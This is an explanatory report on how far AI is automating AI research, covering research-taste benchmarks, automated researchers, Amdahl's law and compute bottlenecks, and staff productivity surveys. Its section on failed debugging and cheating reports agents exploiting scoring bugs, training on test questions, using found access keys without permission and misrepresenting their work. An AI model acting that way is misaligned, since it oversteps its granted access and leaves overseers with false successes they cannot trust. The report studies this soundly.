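Anthropic compared the next step an AI proposed in real research sessions with the step the human researcher had taken. Judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's step in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%, according to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*. By this measure, AI is level with researchers or slightly ahead on single decisions within a project that someone else has already chosen.

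AI is much worse at deciding what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task gives the model a number to improve, whereas an experiment in *TasteVal* returns a result that can guide the next one.

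OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

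People may underrate help they receive in small pieces, so these accounts are weak evidence about AI's exact share of the work. They do suggest that AI has begun to contribute to ideas in pretraining, mostly by improving ideas that people bring to it. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

### Whole research projects

An agent that is good at separate skills may not be able to combine them over days of work. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment called *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. A score of 0% means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 100% means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

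Two human researchers had reached a score of 23% after a week. AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings with one another reached 97%. Chan and colleagues cite this as a case in which AI beat human experts at research. But people had picked the problem and defined the score, and the agents could check their progress against it as often as they liked. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

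The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, took on more of the research process by generating ideas, running the experiments and writing the papers. *Nature* published an account of it in March 2026. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one passed peer review. People had chosen which three to submit, and workshops have a lower bar for acceptance than the conferences that host them. The system could therefore produce acceptable minor research at least occasionally, using models from early 2025.

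By September 2026, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern". Help Net Security describes it as able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Someone else must still define the task well, which is often much of the difficulty in research. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

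### Improvements to AI training

AI has already found improvements that developers use to train AI. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system made an important piece of the code behind Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

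In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on improving nanochat, a small language-model project he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent had worked on a small model, but the changes also helped a larger one.

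If better algorithms normally make training three times as efficient each year, which is within the range given earlier, a 1% saving is worth a little over three days of ordinary progress, and Karpathy's saving about five and a half weeks. The agent made that much progress in two days of unattended work, but nanochat had received far less attention than a leading company's training code, and the agent can't find the same 20 improvements again. The 1% saving came from a system that thousands of engineers had good reason to optimise. At Google's scale it saves a lot of money, but it adds very little to the research ability of the next model.

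Both systems could also score their attempts quickly and automatically. AlphaEvolve could time a piece of code, and Karpathy's agent could train a small model in minutes and measure how well it predicted text. Many changes to a leading model can be judged only after a large training run, which is too expensive to repeat 700 times.

### Failed debugging, cheating and unreliable results

The system card for GPT-6, OpenAI's published account of the model's abilities and risks, includes a set of debugging problems from the company's own research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Mistakes in research code are often hard to spot because the code still runs, and the model being trained just turns out slightly worse than it should. A researcher has to suspect a fault before looking for one. An AI agent that takes the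 poor result at face value may conclude that a good idea doesn't work.

Agents also sometimes cheat. In June 2025 METR reported that recent models had exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked the models about this, their answers showed they could recognise that users wouldn't want it. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Others found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions and misrepresent their work.

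A false success is worse for research than a visible failure. If an agent fails to launch a training run, somebody notices and fixes it. If it reports an improvement that came from leaked test questions, the company may put the change into its next model and base further experiments on it. Checking for false successes takes skilled human time, and METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a time horizon.

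Even when agents don't cheat, people may need to correct their work. METR found in 2025 that agents often wrote code that scored well on automatic tests but wasn't ready for use, because it lacked adequate test coverage or was poorly formatted and written. Agents were much stronger by late 2026, but OpenAI's researchers still complained that work that looked finished could contain mistakes people had to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

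*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem more generally. It measures whether agents gave the same result on repeated attempts, coped with small changes to a task, could tell when they were likely to be wrong, and kept their errors from doing serious damage. Across 14 models, large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. The models predate mid-2026, but the nearly flat 80% horizon in OpenAI's data suggests the pattern has continued.

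### Which research skills have reached expert level?

These results don't support a single verdict on AI's ability at research. They fit a rough division by skill, as of late 2026:

| Skill | Compared with human experts | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and optimising code with a clear test | At or above | People in the tests were new to the task |
| Choosing experiments towards a set goal | Above, on one good test | Eight tasks, each with measurable results |
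| Predicting which of two ideas will work | Above | Experts did no better than chance |
| Post-training a small model | Below on average, above on some single targets | Older agents, and an unequal comparison |
| Finding subtle faults in research code | Below on some problems | Few published details |
| Choosing research questions and designing evaluations | Below | Depends on people's judgement of what is useful |
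| Dependable work without supervision | Below | Companies measure this in different ways |

The table places research taste both above and below expert level because taste includes two skills. Given a goal and a way to measure progress, the best models now seem to choose experiments better than most researchers would. They are still poor at finding the goal themselves. Many forecasts treat these as one skill, which hides the fact that AI has taken over choosing experiments, and so saving compute, before setting the direction of research.

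Nearly all the tests leave out some things that matter at a leading company. They last hours or days, whereas a research programme can run for a year and change course several times. They use small models, and what works in a small model may fail in a large one. Most measure AI alone or people alone, although in nearly all current research the two work together, and a person can set the direction and catch the worst errors. The tests are therefore a poor guide to what a mixed team can do. Such a team may benefit a good deal from an agent that fails half its tasks, if someone can quickly identify the failures.

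## How much can research speed up while people or computing power still limit part of it?

A team that hands its coding to AI agents still has to choose research questions, check the agents' work and wait for experiments to finish. As coding gets faster, these slower parts take up more of the total time and eventually limit how fast the research can go. The possible speed-up depends on how large the slow parts are and whether anything can make up for them.

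### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If that part used to take a fraction *f* of the time and now runs *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 90 of those hours of work ten times faster while people do the other 10 at their usual speed. The AI's part then takes 9 hours and the whole project takes 19, which is about 5.3 times faster. If the AI did its part a hundred times faster, the project would take 10.9 hours, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time, people would still need their 10 hours, so the project can never go more than ten times faster.

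Beyond that point, making the AI faster barely speeds up the project, but an AI that can take over half of the remaining human work raises the maximum speed-up from 10 to 20. If people have to spend five hours finding mistakes in the AI's work, however, the 19-hour project takes 24 hours and the speed-up drops from 5.3 to 4.2. This is one reason unreliable agents speed up research less than their best results suggest.

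### When one input can make up for another

Research teams can often partly make up for whatever is slowing them down, which Amdahl's law does not account for. A team short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully, and a team short of good ideas can try many mediocre ones.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will use σ% more labour per unit of compute. At σ = 0 the company needs the two in fixed proportions, and Amdahl's law treats the tasks in a project in the same way. The usual formula, with equal weights on compute *K* and labour *L*, is

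output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, so a company with 100 times the labour and the same compute gets 10 times the output. At σ = 0.5, it gets about twice the output, and adding more labour can never more than double it. The table shows the results for values of σ between these two.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
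|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Any elasticity of substitution below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling may be so high that it hardly matters at first. Output also depends on the weight given to each input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of a third instead of a half, 100 times the labour gives only 4.6 times the output instead of 10, even in the Cobb–Douglas case.

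### Tasks that people still do

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI research almost directly. It assumes that tasks AI can do never hold up the work, so people can move to the remaining tasks. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human labour. METR guessed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which would multiply the human labour on each remaining task by 1.33 to 2. The multiplier would be 10 if *f* were 90% and 100 if it were 99%.

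In this model, automation follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows and never quite reaches 100%. With METR's range of slopes, going from 50% to 90% automation takes 27 to 10,000 times as much effective compute. At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, that would take between a year and a half and four years.

A hundredfold gain in labour would produce a much smaller gain in research, however. METR combines labour and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function that gives labour only 12% to 35% of the weight. If a company's staff and compute stayed fixed, 99% automation would therefore multiply its research output by only 1.6 to 5. METR forecasts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, but it also assumes that companies keep adding chips and people.

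Tadepalli relaxes the assumption that nothing can make up for the human tasks. In his model, σ between research tasks is 0.61, so plenty of AI work on some tasks can partly compensate for scarce human work on others. With unlimited AI labour, the ceiling on research capacity is

(1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could do alone. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's limit, which is 10 when AI can do 90% of the work. At σ = 0.61 the ceiling is about 370. Nobody has unlimited AI labour, though. If the AI labour is worth ten times the human staff, Tadepalli's formula gives 11 times the research capacity, and if it is worth a hundred times the staff, the formula gives 68. A company that has automated most of its research may be short of AI workers well before it is short of people.

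The value of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy, not from a measurement of AI research, and is based mostly on how capital and labour replace each other in that economy. Tadepalli's range runs from 0 to 0.83. At 90% automation, that range includes anything from a firm tenfold limit on the speedup to no practical limit.

### Can automation outrun the hard tasks?

The share of research work left to people can shrink over time. If it halves every year, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law doubles every year, so the need for human work sets no permanent cap on the speedup. How fast AI takes over tasks can then matter more than how much it has already taken over.

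Tom Davidson built a large model of this process in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute, although anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The model simulates how fast effective compute grows as people invest more and AI takes over more of the work on software, chips and everything else. In the model, more output on one task only partly makes up for less on another, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the others.

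With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if AI gives no help and about 5 if it does, so partial automation makes progress about 2.4 times faster on average. Most of that help presumably comes near the end, when few tasks remain to be automated. Across many model runs with varied inputs, the median was 2.9 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for software and hardware research. The transition takes longer in research because it starts sooner, as AI can often do a fifth of research tasks well before it can do a fifth of tasks across the economy.

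Some of the model's inputs are out of date. In a simpler version without AI's help, effective compute grows about threefold a year on average, but actual growth has recently been about tenfold a year. The faster growth would shorten the transition even without automation, but we can't infer from it whether AI's help multiplies the pace by more or less than 2.4.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use more general mathematics. Their most striking result is that automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for explosive growth. This assumes the Cobb–Douglas case, in which tasks that only people can do never impose a ceiling. It also depends on feedback through the whole economy, including chip-making and investment, so automating 13% of one AI company's research might not be enough. Just above the threshold, growth may still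 take decades to become dramatic.

When tasks that still need people limit research, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and growth gradually slows. Davidson and colleagues show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. Chan and colleagues treat that result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

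Tadepalli tries to work around the missing data by using METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, and he estimates how much work is in longer tasks. Under his central estimates, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Automation is fast enough to overcome the human bottleneck in 85% of his simulations, but he also requires AI labour to become cheaper quickly enough, which is much less certain.

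There are two reasons to doubt the 85%. First, Tadepalli counts a task as automated once AI can complete tasks of that length half the time, reasoning that horizons for 50% and 80% success have grown at the same rate. But in OpenAI's figures for its own research, the 80% horizon barely grew during 2026. Second, the calculation treats length as the only kind of difficulty. Choosing a research question may take only an afternoon, but AI is still poor at it. If the last tasks left to people are hard to judge rather than long, each doubling of the horizon will remove far less than 60% of them.

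### Is experiment compute the tighter limit?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which is a large omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand, they would all have to share the same chips.

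Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace this compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering each company's headcount, average pay, training compute and the cost of renting chips. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over this period. If the companies increased compute per employee by more than 1% for each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to staff, then σ, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 and labour and compute are good substitutes.

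Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that many AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips. But companies may have bought so much compute for another reason. Perhaps a new method is worth testing only on a model close in size to the largest ones. A company whose biggest training run grows tenfold would then need ten times the research compute to run the same number of useful tests, and would have to buy it whatever the price.

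Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ again, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The new estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a company that has plenty of researchers but can't run more near-frontier experiments would gain nothing from adding more researchers, whether human or AI.

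The same history thus shows that the companies needed the compute they paid for only if useful experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. Otherwise, they were taking advantage of cheap compute.

The data can't settle whether limited compute puts a ceiling on the speedup. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. Getting the ratio wrong would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but they acknowledge that a changing ratio could badly distort the near-frontier estimate. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the near-frontier equation, so the very close fit they report is little evidence that this version is right. When they calculated compute prices another way, the raw-compute estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar,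 but it implies a ceiling, while their original estimate implied none.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each research team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

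### Could researchers manage with fewer large experiments?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, gives several ways around a compute shortage. One is to run small experiments and extrapolate the results to full size. Davidson points out that over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. Progress in algorithms didn't slow, as it should have if those experiments were essential.

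This is a good argument that near-frontier experiments aren't strictly necessary, but it doesn't show that small ones are just as good. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some efficiency gains appear only at large scale, so a small experiment might miss them or make them look like failures. Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible explanation that favours Davidson. Companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were always scaling up and had little reason to look for others. A company with fixed compute would look for other methods, but nobody knows how much it would find.

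Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, even if the number of chips stays fixed. The gain is smaller if researchers need to test ideas on the newest and most capable models, because the level they need to test at rises with every improvement in algorithms.

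The evidence is better for choosing experiments well. Claude Opus 5.5's advantage over human experts in *TasteVal* is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips, for a company that has run out of them. Forethought also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The survey was small and about an imaginary company, but it addresses the effect of better researchers. The usual estimates of σ leave this out because they are based on adding more workers, while AIs that do research could also become smarter and think faster.

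Some useful work needs hardly any experiment compute. AI can improve scaffolding, speed up code and end failing experiments early, and a company can keep making progress if even one such route stays open. But the easy routes may offer only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of chip-level code that runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, which AI can at most double. They also show how a burst of progress can stall when training depends on two processes and AI improves only one of them. Once the improved process uses almost no compute, the other accounts for nearly all of it and limits further gains, just as the remaining human hours do under Amdahl's law. They expect growth spurts of this kind.

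The maximum speed-up is still a matter of judgement. Economists' estimates for other industries mostly imply that, with compute held fixed, the limit on how much faster AI software could progress is somewhere between 2 and 100 times. One estimate for American manufacturing, at σ = 0.7, gives a limit of about six. Davidson finds a limit below ten implausible and thinks the true value of σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This is an informed opinion about the disputed limit, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. He is surely right, though, that factory data are a poor guide. They usually cover only a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while full automation of AI research could change the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of thousands.

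Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. In a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, METR (2026) lists shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but does not consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

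### Practical brakes inside AI companies

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models have become central to building new ones, but argues that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. One source of friction is the limit on how many agents a person can use well. A researcher with three or four agents gets a lot more done. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents also tend to come up with similar ideas, because they are copies of similar models, so a thousand agents explore fewer than a thousand directions.

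Lambert also thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, whereas the best researchers make many improvements work together in a single model. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at anything else. His earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, gives an example from his work on the Tülu 3 model. A small training dataset meant to teach the model to follow instructions unexpectedly improved its mathematics too. An agent told to raise the mathematics score would have had no obvious reason to try that dataset.

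The last limit is political, since research leaders have to decide which projects get scarce chips. Lambert doubts they will let AI systems spend billions of dollars of compute unsupervised.

The limit on supervision is the least certain of these, because it assumes that a person has to think of the tasks. Anthropic's automated researchers came up with their own ideas, but their best method brought no significant improvement in a production system, which fits Lambert's point about narrowness. Companies are already giving AI workers many more chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But OpenAI chose to give this compute to AI labour, and people can still keep control of the large training runs.

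Lambert was arguing partly against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes many times faster within a few years. According to a reader's reply to Interconnects, *AI 2027* estimates that research would be about five times faster once AI could do all the coding, and 25 times faster once AI could do all the research with the equivalent of about eight million workers. The reader, who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely, expected automated coding to make research only about three times faster. Even in these optimistic estimates, research speeds up by far less than the amount of labour increases.

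### Speed-ups before full automation

Both limits apply at once. The next table uses Amdahl's law for the work people still do and assumes that AI's share takes no time. It then combines the resulting gain in labour with a fixed supply of experiment compute. Each figure is the pace of research relative to the same staff and chips without AI.

| How experiment compute limits research | AI does 50% of the labour | AI does 90% | AI does 99% |
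|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Cobb–Douglas, labour's weight one third | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| σ = 0.83, equal weights | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| σ = 0.5, equal weights | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| σ = 0, fixed proportions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 50% automation, research goes at most twice as fast because people are the main limit, and the assumptions about compute make little difference. At 90%, research goes ten times as fast only if compute isn't a limit at all. Under the assumptions in the middle rows, it goes about two to three times as fast.

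Those rows leave out any gain from choosing better experiments, which would raise the speedup in every row. If AI makes experiment compute go 2.3 times as far, as it did in *TasteVal*, research at 90% automation would go roughly 2.3 to 4.8 times as fast across the rows with a compute limit, with the bottom row at 2.3. The gain at a large company could be smaller or larger than on that test.

A speed-up of about two to five times therefore seems plausible when people still do a tenth of the research labour and AI does the rest. A larger speed-up is possible if AI's work can partly substitute for people's, as in Tadepalli's model, or if small experiments turn out to be good enough. If people have to spend much of their time checking AI's work, the speed-up will probably be smaller.

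These figures are for software research with compute held fixed. The company in the earlier example gets fivefold growth a year from chips and twofold from software. If its software progress ran at two to five times the usual pace, its overall progress would be about 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast. Speeding up overall progress tenfold would require almost complete automation, a way around the compute limit, and improvements that keep making further improvements easier to find.

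## How much faster do AI companies work because of AI?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, the AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. This doesn't mean that the company worked five times as fast, even though people wrote less than a fifth of the code. The share of code that AI writes is only one of four measures that people often confuse. The second is output per engineer, the amount of code each engineer adds in a given time. The third is uplift on coding, the factor by which AI speeds up the writing of useful code. The fourth is uplift on AI research as a whole, which is how much faster research advances than it would with the same people and chips but no AI.

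An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a research project used to take 40 hours, and the researcher spent 20 of them writing 1,000 lines of code. With an AI agent writing 900 of those lines, the researcher spends 10 hours on the code, mostly explaining the task and checking the result. The researcher also has the agent write 3,000 lines of code for charts and small tools that nobody would have written by hand. These take almost no human time and add almost nothing to the research. The project now takes 30 hours.

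| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 97.5% |
| Code per hour of the researcher's time | 5.3 times as much |
| Uplift on coding | 2 times |
| Uplift on AI research as a whole | 1.17 times |

The last figure is low because half the researcher's work hasn't sped up and the experiments still run on the same chips. The figure comes from a rule that Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, takes from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. If AI makes researchers *U* times as productive and compute grows by a factor of *C*, research speeds up by a factor of about *U*^0.55 × *C*^0.45. Here *U* is 40/30 and *C* is 1.

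### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines of code merged into production that the company's records attribute to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. An October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog included a guess that AI could write 90% of a company's code and still leave its engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort.

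Output per engineer is somewhat more informative. At Anthropic, it was flat from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa estimated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers are if they produce eight times as much code. He assumed they used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. In the Cobb–Douglas case, with equal weights on code and other work, productivity rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

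The estimated productivity gain hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers move time from coding to the work that is holding them up. To produce eight times the code in less time, they must code about 23 times faster, and the time they free makes them 2.75 times as productive overall. With an elasticity of 2, they spend more time coding, so coding 4.8 times faster is enough to explain the extra code, and they become 2.9 times as productive. Fixed proportions are impossible on these assumptions, because researchers who could use extra code only alongside a matching increase in other work could at most have doubled their code output.

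The result depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. With Kwa's central correction for this, eight times as much code counts as only 4.4 times as much, and the productivity gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. His overall estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

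Under Greenblatt's rule, a 2.5-fold productivity gain would speed up research as a whole by a factor of about 1.7 if the supply of chips stayed fixed. METR's forecasting model gives labour less weight, so the same gain would speed up research by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4.

Converting researchers' productivity into the speed of research is a large source of disagreement. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold productivity gain from AI. The company estimated that AI would have to help them roughly ten times as much to double its overall progress, which would put the required gain near 40-fold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt replied that a 40-fold acceleration of labour would far more than double progress, and guessed that about fivefold would be enough to double it. The rule that Kwa uses gives 3.5-fold.

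### Work that agents do with little supervision

In March 2026, AI did about 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people giving it no more than broad oversight. By August the share had reached 26%, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. If people would otherwise have done that 26% themselves, and they still do the other 74% at their old speed, Amdahl's law implies that the labour goes 1.35 times as fast. Any help that AI gives with the other 74% would raise that figure.

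The gain is smaller if agents spend some of their time on work that people would have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says such work wouldn't have happened without AI, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

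By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the median had been close to zero in February and about $150 in June. His best guess was that the median jumped when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

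These figures show how much AI the researchers use, which may have little to do with how much they gain from it. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had many more chips than in 2025, so AI can't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind these measures.

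A drop in requests for help is a more direct sign of a gain. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments. Such problems used to take time from both the person who was stuck and the person who helped.

People still supply most of the judgement. Anthropic's test of next steps in research, on which its models scored level with researchers or slightly ahead, makes the models look too good because the company deliberately picked moments when the researcher went on to take a detour. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects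 of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Staff surveys and why they may run high

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each new model. The first row below comes from wunan, a forum user who quoted Anthropic's published account of Claude Opus 4.5. The last two rows come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Date | Model | Who answered | Reported gain in productivity |
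|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | 4 times (median) |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Staff using the model | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Newest internal model | Staff in informal polls | About 12 times |

The surveys reached different groups, so the rows don't form a clean trend. The March survey, which had the most careful wording, asked people to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic still thought the true gain was somewhat lower than people reported.

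METR gives these surveys little weight. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It thought even less of the October polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called them very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. If everyone writes code faster but the code waits for review, each person can honestly report a large gain while the company's gain is much smaller. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

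People also find it easier to notice speed than value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Both answers can be right. Kwa describes colleagues who have AI build a web page for watching long-running agents, or redo a project's entire statistical method as a single check. If such a job takes one hour instead of 20, the speed-up is 20-fold, but the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on it, and it may be worth no more than an ordinary hour's work.

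Respondents to METR's survey estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. They estimated 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave some of the lower estimates, which METR considers a tentative reason to doubt the higher ones.

### Why trials may run low

METR (2025) ran a trial that measured experienced open-source developers' speed instead of relying on their impressions, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. If people at AI companies made the same error today, a reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. However, they have far more practice with these tools, and the tools are much better.

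Unlike a count of lines of code, a trial also includes the time people spend fixing agents' code that passes automatic tests but fails human review. On this trial's tasks, agents' code that passed the tests usually failed review.

The 2025 result is now out of date. A later trial by METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, according to the AI Futures Project, but by then the method had become less reliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial missed them. It also lacked many of the most active AI users. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound and expects the problem to get worse as AI improves.

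Such a trial can miss other gains. It times one task at a time, while a researcher with several agents may work on several tasks at once. It also compares ways of doing a preselected task, so it leaves out new projects that are worth doing only with AI.

METR has since piloted a different design, in which everybody uses AI and only the model varies. Participants got either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of their own time to make a fine-tuning program run faster, according to a note by METR. Because nobody has to give up AI, people have less reason to decline to take part. But this design measures the gain from one model to the next, so comparing today's researchers with researchers who have no AI would require adding up many such gains.

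### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

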